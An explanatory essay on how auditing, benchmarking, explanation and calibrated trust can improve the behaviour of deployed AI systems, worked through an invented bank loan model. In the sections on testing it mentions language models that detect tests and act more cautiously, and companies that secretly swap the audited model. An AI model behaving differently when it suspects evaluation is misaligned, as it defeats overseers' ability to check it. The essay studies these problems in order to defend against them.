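# Auditing, benchmarking, explainability and trust as ways to improve the ethical behaviour of deployed AI systems

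## The four practices and how they are meant to work together

Machine-learning systems are programs that learn patterns from past data. Banks, hospitals, employers and governments use them to score loan applicants, read scans, sort job applications and answer questions from the public. Some of these systems have treated one group worse than another, given false information or caused harm their makers did not intend. Researchers and companies commonly propose four practices to address these problems: auditing the system, scoring it on benchmarks, explaining its outputs, and building trust that the facts justify.

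"Ethical behaviour" here means what a system does to people, judged by standards such as non-discrimination, honesty and avoiding harm. It does not mean that the system has a conscience. A loan model that wrongly refuses young applicants behaves unethically even if nobody wrote a rule against them. The grouping of the four practices comes from a short review, *Considerations for a More Ethical Approach to Data in AI* (Baird and Schuller, 2020), which makes the same distinction. It separates the ethics of AI, which concerns decisions by the people who build systems, from machine ethics, the attempt to give machines the ability to make ethical decisions.

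### The terms

An audit is a systematic evaluation of an AI system, or of the organisation running it, against stated claims or standards. An auditor starts from a claim that could be false, such as "this model refuses requests from men and women at the same rate", and collects evidence for and against it. Playing with a chatbot and reporting odd answers is not an audit, because it doesn't test the chatbot against a claim or standard. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish verification (checking whether a specific claim is true) from evaluation (measuring or describing a system's properties), and propose audits that do both.

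A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The items stay fixed so that two models, or two versions of the same model, are tested on the same questions. When each item has a known answer, scoring means counting the correct answers. Another AI model often scores open-ended replies using a rubric.

An explanation gives a person the reason a system produced a particular output, such as "your application failed mainly because you have lived at your address for only four months." Interpretability is the study of how a model works inside. Baird and Schuller associate explanation with "why" and interpretability with "how", and note that many writers treat the two words as synonyms. A researcher can learn about a model by finding the part of a neural network that responds to income, but that finding doesn't help a refused applicant until somebody turns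 it into a reason he can check.

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system, and trustworthiness is the set of qualities that justify depending on it. In *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*, Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019) draw on research on organisations to list what people look for when deciding whether to trust: ability, benevolence and integrity. Later work added predictability. Tests can show ability, but users can judge benevolence and integrity only indirectly, through the company that develops or applies the system. Use is a poor sign of trust, since people who see no alternative will use a service they distrust.

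Trust differs from the other three practices because it is someone else's response to a system, not something a developer can carry out. Toreini and colleagues therefore name fairness, explainability, auditability and safety as the technologies, and treat trust as what those technologies might bring about. That scheme is probably cleaner, but Baird and Schuller's keeps the user in view, including the possibility that users trust an untrustworthy system or distrust a trustworthy one.

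### Where the practices sit in the making of a system

Baird and Schuller place their four considerations (auditing, benchmarking, confidence and trust, explainability and interpretability) along a workflow of data collection, model building, evaluation, and deployment. Benchmarking comes late, once there is a model to compare. Auditing belongs at every stage in their diagram, but they say developers commonly do it only in the early ones.

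Their own concern was data, especially selection bias, which arises when the data misrepresent the people the system will be used on, and centralised storage, where one company holds everybody's records and outsiders cannot inspect them. Part of their remedy is decentralised networks in which individuals decide what to share. They also report a finding that models can lean towards one gender even when the data set is balanced, so good data alone cannot solve the problem.

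The review proposes that the four practices improve behaviour when used together, but contains no experiment to test this. The tools of the time did little to combine them. Baird and Schuller list nine ethics tools from companies and universities and mark which of the four practices each one serves. None serves all four, and only one, IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit, serves three.

### One loan model, from data to deployment

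An invented example shows what each practice is supposed to contribute to the next. A bank wants a model that estimates each applicant's probability of repaying, and it gathers the records of 50,000 past loans. An auditor finds that people under 25 took out 6 per cent of these loans, although they make up 15 per cent of applicants. They are underrepresented because the bank's staff turned down most young applicants for years, and the records only cover people who received loans. The auditor notes this gap in the data's documentation.

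The bank then builds the model, and its engineers run a tool that produces feature attributions, which are numbers for how much each input contributed to the output. For young applicants, time at the current address often contributes the most. The model isn't given applicants' ages, but few 22-year-olds have lived anywhere for long, so address history can act as a proxy for age. This gives the auditor a reason to check for age discrimination, but does not prove it.

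The bank has kept 10,000 of the loans out of training as a benchmark. The scoring rule counts how often the model would have refused a borrower who in fact repaid. Overall, it would have refused 814 of 9,350 such borrowers (8.7 per cent), but the rate was much higher for those under 25, at 110 of 550 (20 per cent), than for those aged 25 or over, at 704 of 8,800 (8 per cent).

At this point the score and the explanation become audit evidence. The bank promises in its policy that this error rate will differ by no more than five percentage points between age groups, but the measured difference is twelve. The audit needs both pieces of evidence because the score measures the gap without explaining it, and the attribution only suggests a possible cause. The data documentation shows that the young borrowers in the benchmark were all picked out by staff as safe, so the error rate for young applicants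 in general is unknown. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) treats test results as one type of audit evidence, alongside logs, monitoring outputs, data, documentation and deployment records.

The finding leads to a repair if somebody acts on it. Suppose the bank stops using address history, lends to a trial group of young applicants it would previously have refused, adds their records to the data and retrains the model. On the same benchmark, the model now wrongly refuses 55 of the 550 young borrowers (10 per cent) and, as before, 8 per cent of the others.

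In deployment, a loan officer sees the score, a short explanation and a summary of the audit, including its warning that there was little data on young applicants. If this works as intended, she relies on the score for a 45-year-old applicant but examines a 22-year-old's application more closely herself. A refused applicant gets a reason he can dispute. His complaint goes into a log, and the next audit starts from that log. Audits have to be repeated because borrowers and models change. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, and want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

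Toreini and colleagues call this sequence a chain of trust. In their account, better data cleaning raises users' trust only once someone shows them the improvement. If so, a bank could also gain trust by claiming an improvement it had not made.

### Calibrated confidence

The officer also needs to know how much to rely on a single score. Baird and Schuller use the term "confidence" for a measurable quantity on which a person can base trust. Confidence is useful here only if it is calibrated, meaning that the system's stated probability of being right matches how often it is right.

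If the loan model gives 1,000 applicants each an 80 per cent chance of repaying and 800 of them repay, the model is calibrated at that level. If 650 repay, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points, and an officer who relies on that estimate will lend too freely.

A model can be calibrated across all applicants and still be wrong about a particular group. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 applicants are 25 or over and 711 of them repay (79 per cent), while 89 of the 100 younger ones repay (89 per cent). The total is still 800, so the model passes, but its score of 80 per cent is nine points too low for the younger applicants. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. In the bank's benchmark, 9,350 of 10,000 borrowers repaid, so a model that gave every borrower a 93.5 per cent chance of repaying would be perfectly calibrated on that set but wouldn't help the bank choose between applicants.

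Neural networks do not automatically produce useful confidence estimates. One popular procedure, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same input through the network several times, switching off a different part of the network each time, and uses the spread of the answers to measure uncertainty. Only a comparison with outcomes can show whether that spread matches the real error rate. Confidence estimates can also inform auditing. Baird and Schuller describe active learning, a way of labelling data in which the software labels the easy items and passes low-confidence ones to a human expert.

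### How an internal audit runs

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a full procedure for companies to audit their own AI systems before launch. Most of the team worked at Google, and they borrowed heavily from aerospace, medical devices and finance. The procedure has five stages, each of which produces documents.

1. **Scoping.** The auditors read the product's requirements and confirm which principles the company has committed itself to. They hardly touch the system. They write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which sets out who might suffer harm and how severe it would be.
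2. **Mapping.** They record who built which part, interview those people, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering in which a team works through the foreseeable failures of a design and their consequences.
3. **Artifact collection.** They check that the paperwork exists. Two documents matter most: a datasheet, which describes how the developers collected the data and for what use, and a model card, which gives the model's intended use and its performance for different groups. Where documents are missing, the auditors can sometimes make the product team write them after the fact.
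4. **Testing.** They try inputs designed to provoke the failures on their list, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage and draw up a repair plan together with the engineers. The whole trail goes into a design history file, from which they distil the audit report. Management can then launch the product, delay it or drop it.

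Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two invented clients. One wants a smile detector that triggers the camera in a photo booth. The audit finds that it works worse for some groups, and the modest remedies are to retrain it on more varied faces and leave the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on. The other client wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm can break up a family and a missed case can leave a child injured or dead, so the audit may lead the client to cancel the project.

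Because the clients are fictional, the paper shows what an audit should contain but offers no evidence that audits catch faults. It acknowledges two weaknesses. Internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit, and there is no agreed threshold for ethical faults, such as how close to equal a model's performance across groups must be. In the loan example, somebody had to choose the figure of five percentage points, and the outcome of the audit depended on it.

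Ethics-based auditing, developed by Jakob Mökander and colleagues, has a similar scope but focuses more on the organisation. An auditor follows a structured process to check the past or present behaviour of a system, a department or a person against chosen ethical principles. A complete audit covers the reasoning behind the system's decisions, its code, and its effects on people. The auditor is outside the normal chain of command but works with the system's owners, and the process is repeated as the system changes. The audit does not determine which principles are right. Some definitions of fairness are incompatible, and an auditor can at most make the bank say which one it chose and defend the choice. Management remains responsible for acting on the findings.

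The approach has been tried in industry. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024) is a case study of AstraZeneca, a pharmaceutical company that published principles for ethical data and AI in November 2020 and let each business area build its own structures to carry them out. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024) follows the company over two years and reports that external review produced valuable feedback on its governance. Three of the paper's contributors worked in AstraZeneca's data office, so this is partly a participants' account. Better governance also does not necessarily change how an AI system affects patients.

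### Kinds of audit

Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, sorts audits by who does them, what they examine, how and when.

The simplest classification of audits by who conducts them has three categories. In an internal audit, the developer examines its own system. In an external audit, outsiders examine it without the developer's cooperation, for instance by testing a public product. In a third-party audit, outsiders work with the developer's cooperation and access. But usage varies. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, keep an older convention in which a "second party" is a contractual partner or someone that partner hires, and they note that some writers use "external" and "third-party" interchangeably. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves "third-party" for auditors with no contract with the developer. It is therefore worth checking who paid for a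 "third-party audit" and who could have stopped its publication.

Internal auditors see more than external auditors and see it earlier, but they are harder to believe. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) says that the public does not regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely communicate the results. It also notes that an external audit after deployment can delay repairs while harm spreads.

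Diakopoulos, drawing on Mökander and others, divides what auditors examine into the model, the product built around it, and the governance of both. The loan model might pass an audit by itself even if branch staff override its scores for applicants they dislike.

Access to the AI system limits how much of this can be done. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines four kinds of access, which the loan example can illustrate.

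| Access | What the auditor gets | A use in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Submit invented applicants who differ only in address history and compare the decisions |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities | See how narrowly each applicant failed |
| White-box | The whole model, including weights and internal activity, and the ability to retrain it | Trace how the model uses address history |
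| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, deployment details, the company's own test results | Discover that staff used to refuse most young applicants |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited. Casper and colleagues argue that it is not enough. Auditors cannot try every possible input, so the result depends on their guesses about which ones to test, and a developer who knows the test can fix the tested cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The two positions are compatible. Even full access to the model would not be sufficient. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while researchers and users often see behaviour that never arises in controlled tests. *How frontier AI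 companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adds that auditors need operational information to test whether a company's controls work in the real world.

How much access an audit needs seems to depend on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks as auditors and varied their size, what they could see and how many queries they could make. One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. For all but the smallest auditing networks, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Another task was to detect when a developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditing network that saw only the final yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50, where 0.5 is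 guessing and 1 is perfect, however many queries it made. Access to raw scores and internal layers raised the score by roughly 0.2 on average.

These were small artificial classifiers, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to a commercial system, but the pattern still makes sense. A regulator can measure the bank's refusal rates by age from outside with enough queries, but she needs internal access if she suspects the bank of doctoring its answers.

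Choosing when to audit involves a similar trade-off. Auditing a system before deployment can prevent harm, but auditors have to guess how people will use it. After deployment they can examine its real behaviour, but by then it has already affected people.

### Three links

The scheme can improve how deployed systems treat people only if three things happen in order, and each must be tested against evidence.

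People using these practices must find the faults that are there. In the loan example, they must notice the problems with address history and the missing young borrowers, even though an overall error rate of 8.7 per cent would have seemed good enough to stop checking.

Somebody must fix the problems that an audit finds. Diakopoulos stresses that an audit produces information but does not guarantee accountability, because others have to understand the findings and use them. A bank, for example, can commission an excellent audit and then not act on it.

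Finally, the loan officer's trust must match how reliable the model is. She should rely on it more after the repair than before, and less where it has little data. If a fluent explanation or a certificate would have raised her trust just as much without the repair, the practices have made the bank's customers worse off.

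## What theory says each practice can and cannot establish

Some limits on the four practices come from arithmetic or logic, so better auditors and bigger budgets will not remove them. These limits affect which faults people can find and how closely trust in a system can match the facts about it. Theory is less useful on whether anyone repairs a fault, because that depends on companies and regulators.

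### Why an audit has to choose a standard

The bank in the loan example promised that its rate of wrongful refusals would differ by no more than five percentage points between age groups. It could have promised other kinds of equality, but a bank usually cannot keep all of these promises at once.

The best-known dispute over this concerns COMPAS, commercial software that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who had not reoffended, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups, because a similar share of the defendants rated high-risk in each group went on to reoffend.

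Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are compatible, and that a gap like the one ProPublica found follows from the equality Northpointe was defending. Her proof relates four quantities, each measured within one group:

- the base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffend;
- the positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend;
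- the true positive rate, TPR, is the share of reoffenders who get a high-risk rating;
- the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders who get a high-risk rating.

They always satisfy this identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate follows arithmetically from the TPR, the PPV and the base rate p. The tool correctly flags a share TPR × p of the group, and for each correct flag there are, on average, (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the share wrongly flagged by the share who do not reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and a TPR of 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2.

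| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags (60% of them) | 300 | 120 |
| Wrong flags (20% of all flags) | 75 | 30 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 75/500 = 15% | 30/800 = 3.75% |

A harmless member of group A is four times as likely as a harmless member of group B to get a high-risk rating, even though the tool is equally accurate for both groups in the other two respects. The difference comes entirely from the groups' different base rates.

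In COMPAS data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and true positive rate were the same for both groups, this difference in base rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

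The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the tool's flags are never wrong, but both are rare in real data. Chouldechova finds that if COMPAS kept PPV equal and also had equal false positive rates, it would have to miss about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let PPV differ, for instance by using a different cut-off score for each group. She also finds that small departures from equal PPV allow a wide range of error rates. Outside those cases of equal base rates or perfect flags, the theorem therefore rules out exact equality on all the measures at once, but a tool can often come fairly close on several.

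The statement "we tested the system for fairness" is therefore incomplete unless the auditor names the measure used. The tool in the table would pass an audit for equal PPV but fail the bank's five-point rule, because its false positive rates are 11.25 points apart. New York City's rule for hiring software uses another measure, the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. An auditor cannot determine the right measure by mathematics alone, because it depends on who is harmed by each kind of error. Choosing a measure involves a judgement about those harms, even if the auditor doesn't explain it.

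The Broward County data record only the reoffending that the authorities caught, and no choice of measure can fix this. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that put police clearance rates at 46 per cent for violent crimes and 19.4 per cent for property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the base rates are wrong, and so is every measure that depends on them.

### What a clean run of tests can show

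Suppose the auditor has settled on a standard, runs n independent tests and sees no failures. A system with a true failure rate of p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below this bound, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After 1,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000. The expected number of failures in use is the number of queries multiplied by the failure rate, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sets out for language models. A system that passes all 1,000 tests could therefore still fail up to 3,000 times in a million uses, though the true number may be zero. To rule out more than three failures in a million uses, an auditor needs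 a million clean tests.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result, with no harmful output on any prompt, should change somebody's mind. Her example is AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 prompts that try to draw harmful output from a model. She compares the hypothesis that the model produces harmful output for 1 prompt in 1,000 with the hypothesis that it does so for 1 in 2,000. A clean result is 0.77 times as likely under the worse hypothesis as under the better one. Somebody who began by thinking the two equally likely should still give the worse one a 43 per cent chance, so they have learned very little. If the rates are instead 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean result cuts the odds of the worse hypothesis by a factor of about 14.

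Safety benchmarks of ordinary size can therefore give good evidence about common harms and almost none about rare ones. Kaur calculates that with at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds once the harm rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000. But with 520 prompts and a harm rate above roughly 1 in 750, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure.

Auditors can also do better than a fixed list of tests by red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately attack a system and adapt as they go. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to give the same evidence about a 1-in-1,000 harm. But this inference requires knowing how often the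 campaign succeeds against safe models, and companies often report only the rate at which attacks succeed. If the campaign would also succeed against 90 per cent of safe models, its failure is no evidence that the model is safe.

The 3/n bound also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of 50 questions are closer to 50 tests than to 1,000, which would put the bound nearer 6 per cent than 0.3 per cent. The bank's benchmark contained only borrowers whom staff had already judged safe, so even a perfect score would put no limit on errors among the kind of applicants staff used to reject. A language model may also detect that it is being tested and respond more cautiously. More tests of the same sort would then measure that cautious behaviour more precisely but reveal little about how the model behaves when it does not detect a test.

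### Whether the audited model is the one in use

An audit is also of little use if the company then deploys a different model. Volkswagen's diesel cars, exposed in 2015, ran software that behaved differently in tests than on the road. A company can also switch models to save money. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that companies may serve customers a compressed version of a model without disclosing it. Outsiders will struggle to detect such a switch, as Goyal and colleagues' auditing networks did when given only yes-or-no predictions.

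One remedy is to give the auditor the weights, but companies regard these as trade secrets. Cryptographers have a tool for this kind of standoff, the zero-knowledge proof, with which one party convinces another that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, propose a framework for using such proofs in audits. In outline, it could work like this:

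1. The company publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights. The string fixes the weights without disclosing them.
2. The auditor examines the model that matches the commitment.
3. When the model later answers a query, the company rewrites the calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications, and produces a proof that the committed weights, applied to that input, give that output.
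4. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment without ever seeing the weights.

Proving every answer this way takes a lot of computation, so several teams have proposed schemes that need less but give weaker guarantees. Immaculate, described by Scaramuzza and colleagues, produces full proofs only for a random sample of requests. If the sample is 1 per cent and the company secretly uses another model for 300 requests, the chance of sampling at least one of them is about 95 per cent, which is another instance of the rule of three. Priveri splits the calculation among several parties and hides test inputs among the real ones, but it works only if the parties do not collude. Arc issues short "receipts" for a calculation and does not need special hardware or honest partners.

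Some of these tools can prove more than a model's identity. ZKAudit can prove facts about the training process and the training data, such as whether the data included copyrighted work, while the company keeps the data and the weights private. A scheme by Toreini and colleagues calculates fairness measures from encrypted entries on a public board. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs make most sense for on-demand audits of particular decisions, rather than for a constant stream of answers.

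A proof of this kind shows that the audited weights produced the answer, but not that those weights are fair. It also does not help with a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, because the same weights produce both behaviours. The proof covers the instructions, filters and staff around the model only if the company commits to them as well, and it is hard to see how a company could do that for its staff.

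### Whether ethics has answers to score against

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that no benchmark can measure how ethical a system is, because there is no agreed set of right answers to score it against.

Their main example is the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game in which people around the world chose whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A developer could score a car's software by how often its choices match the majority's. But the data describe what people say they would choose, which doesn't establish what a car ought to do.

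They also object to any use of moral dilemmas as test items. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a person off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Some utilitarians would act in both cases, while a follower of Kant would refuse to push, since that uses a person as a means. Philosophers designed such cases to bring out disagreements like this one, so anyone who marks one answer as correct misunderstands their purpose.

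A more basic objection comes from metaethics, the study of what moral claims are. A benchmark of ethics presupposes that there are moral facts and that its makers know them. Many philosophers deny that there are moral facts. Some hold that moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false, and others hold that they are all false. LaCroix and Luccioni don't take sides, but they object that the makers of benchmarks assume an answer to this open question without noticing. They add that even if there were moral facts, real life contains too many rare situations for any data set to cover.

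They propose speaking of values rather than ethics, because anyone who claims a system matches certain values has to say which values and whose.

The argument is a good objection to the label "ethical" but a weaker one to measurement. The point about rare situations is the sampling problem again, and it applies to any benchmark. Someone who denies that there are moral facts could also reply that agreement with the public is the best available target. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) grants this but answers that researchers too often present a sociological fact as if it were an ethical one. If that is the dispute, much of it is about what a score may be called.

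Benchmarks can still test narrow norms that people already accept, whether these come from broad agreement or from law. For *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues built a data set of more than 130,000 examples, asked several workers to label each scenario, and discarded those on which the workers disagreed. They avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing, and counted breaking into a building as wrong although a firefighter might have good reason to do it. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) derived test questions from Austrian medical law, and acknowledges that the answers to some of them, such as those on assisted suicide, might differ in other countries.

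A third option, which requires no theory of ethics, is to hold companies to their own published rules. Ahmed and colleagues took the behaviour guidelines of three developers, generated 20 prompts for each statement in them, and had each developer's own model judge whether its answers complied. Anthropic's model complied in 82 per cent of cases, OpenAI's in 76 per cent and Google's in 64 per cent. The percentages are dated because the models are from 2025 or earlier, but the method can still be used.

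Agreed norms can penalise helpful answers. Most models scored badly on an OpenAI rule about preventing imminent harm, and Ahmed and colleagues found that this was partly because the models had explained how to perform CPR. The rule allowed only generic advice, so an answer that might save a life counted as a violation. Rules can also conflict. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) reports five confirmed inconsistencies among 405 rules extracted from a later version of OpenAI's guidelines. In one, a user asks a model to add comments to a piece of faulty code and return only the code. One rule forbids changes that the user didn't request, while another requires code that runs, so no answer can satisfy both. On the whole, finding so few conflicts supports the view that written norms are consistent enough to test,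 although the search covered only rules of equal rank and may have missed some.

The bigger problem with narrow norms is that they leave out disputed cases. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that language models match people's judgments when people largely agree, but reflect the range of views poorly when people disagree. A benchmark that discards disputed items cannot detect this weakness.

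Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a model may match what people value and still be unable to apply a moral principle to a case. Two people who care about harm, for example, can make opposite decisions if one tries to minimise total harm and the other refuses to harm one person to save others. Testing whether a model can apply principles would require an agreed list of what each moral theory prescribes, but the developers of each benchmark currently make up their own. Construct validity studies test whether existing benchmarks measure even what they are named for.

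### Shapley attribution

A popular way to compute feature attributions, such as those the bank's engineers used, comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied his method to machine learning under the name SHAP.

The inputs play the part of the team. Start with no information about an applicant, reveal the inputs one at a time, and note how much the model's output changes with each. The change depends on the order, so the Shapley value of an input is its average change over all possible orders. For n inputs, with v(S) standing for the output when only the inputs in the set S are known, the value of input i is

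φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a total among inputs that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable inputs get equal shares, an input that never changes the output gets zero, and an input's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each.

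Suppose a loan model has two inputs, income and postcode. For one applicant, it predicts a repayment probability of 0.50 with neither input, 0.60 with income only, 0.40 with postcode only, and 0.30 with both.

| Order | Change due to income | Change due to postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 | 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30 |
| Postcode first | 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 |
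| Average | 0 | −0.20 |

The shares add up to −0.20, the difference between 0.30 and 0.50, as they should. Income changes the output by 0.10 in both contexts, but the two changes cancel, so its share is zero. Given this applicant's postcode, his income lowered his score from 0.40 to 0.30, but if he reads this explanation he will conclude that it made no difference. If the input were age instead of income, an auditor looking for age discrimination might see the zero and stop investigating.

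The rule guarantees that an irrelevant input gets zero, but people can easily make the mistake of inferring that an input that gets zero is irrelevant. An engineer could reveal the problem here by also reporting the interaction between the two inputs. With 20 inputs, though, there are 190 pairs, which is more than most loan applicants would want to read.

It is also unclear what "without postcode" means, since the model was built to receive one. The software has to substitute something, such as the postcodes of other applicants. It can draw these from all applicants or only from those with similar incomes, and the choice can change the result.

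### Impossibility results for feature attribution

The cancelling case is specific to one method, and a better method might avoid it. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result about methods that are both complete and linear. Complete means that the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and linear means that the attribution for a sum of models is the sum of their attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients, both widely used, have these properties. For model classes as flexible as neural networks, the paper shows that a person who uses such attributions to infer how the model would respond to a change in an input may do no better than random guessing.

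Suppose, for example, that a model uses only income and scores an applicant at 0.30, against a baseline of 0.50. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the score and the baseline, so income's attribution must be −0.20. If the model is flexible, its score could rise or fall at slightly higher incomes without changing this attribution. The applicant therefore cannot learn from it whether a pay rise would help her, which is probably what she wanted to know.

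The result describes the worst case. Attributions are informative for a simple linear model, and a real neural network may be better behaved than the theorem allows for. To avoid the problem, the paper suggests choosing the question first and then testing the model on it directly. For example, the bank can rerun the application with a higher income to see whether that would help, which makes the explanation a small audit.

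### Fairwashing

A dishonest company can use explanations to make an unfair system appear fair, a practice that Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) call fairwashing. Many tools explain a complicated model by fitting a simple one to its decisions and presenting the simple one as the explanation. Usually, many simple models fit about equally well, so the company can search through them and publish the one that looks fairest.

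Suppose a bank's model refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants: 240 because their income is below a limit, and 60 with sufficient income because they live in certain postcodes. The bank explains its model with the rule "we refuse applicants whose income is below the limit". That rule matches the model's decision in 940 of the 1,000 cases, but the 60 mismatches are all people refused because of their postcode.

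An auditor who has the individual decisions can catch this by checking how well the explanation fits each group, rather than everyone on average. The 60 applicants are less able to catch it, because each sees one puzzling refusal and has no way of knowing about the other 59.

Using a second, simpler model to explain a black box can mislead people even when nobody intends it to. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that if the simpler model matched the original in every respect, the original would not be a black box and nobody would need the explanation. The simpler model must therefore be wrong somewhere, or else nobody knows how faithful it is.

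### Models that are interpretable by design

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin (2019) argues that it is safer to use a model simple enough to read, because the model is then its own explanation. If a separate explanation is right 90 per cent of the time, its reader cannot tell which cases fall in the other 10 per cent.

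Rudin argues, against the usual objection, that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as criminal records or loan histories. Her best-known example is a one-sentence rule that predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. She reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS, which can use more than a hundred pieces of information. She also argues that when many different models fit a data set about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

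A readable model makes faults easier to find. Anyone can see that this model treats young men more harshly than young women, and can object. But readability does not make the model fair, and Chouldechova's identity applies to it as to any other method of sorting people into two groups.

One reply to Rudin is that her examples use tabular data, whereas for images and language no readable model performs nearly as well as large neural networks. Rudin has worked on image classifiers that explain a decision by showing similar training images, but nothing comparable exists for a general-purpose chatbot. Another reply is that simple types of model are not always easy to understand. Lipton (2018) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a linear model with enough inputs, or a decision tree with enough branches, is no easier to follow than a neural network.

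The third reply is that people may not need to understand the model at all. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, because experience and trials showed that it did. On this view, careful testing matters more than explanation. Afroogh and colleagues similarly want experts to certify systems by checking their predictions against real outcomes, with interpretability research as a technical aid for developers. But drug trials work because drugs stay the same and their outcomes are measurable. Testing can replace understanding where both conditions hold, and the limits on sampling show how much testing that takes when failures are rare.

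Rudin seems to have the stronger argument for loans, parole and hiring, since a company that uses a black box for these decisions should at least have to show what it gains. Her advice is hard to apply to language models, except by not using them for such decisions.

### Warranted trust

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, provide a standard for judging whether any of these practices produces the right kind of trust. In their account, a user always trusts a system to do something specific, which they call a contract, and accepts some risk that it will not. The loan officer may trust the model to rank 45-year-old applicants but not 22-year-olds. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract.

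Trust in a system is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. If an officer trusts a good model because she likes its interface, her trust is unwarranted, because she would trust a bad model with the same interface just as much.

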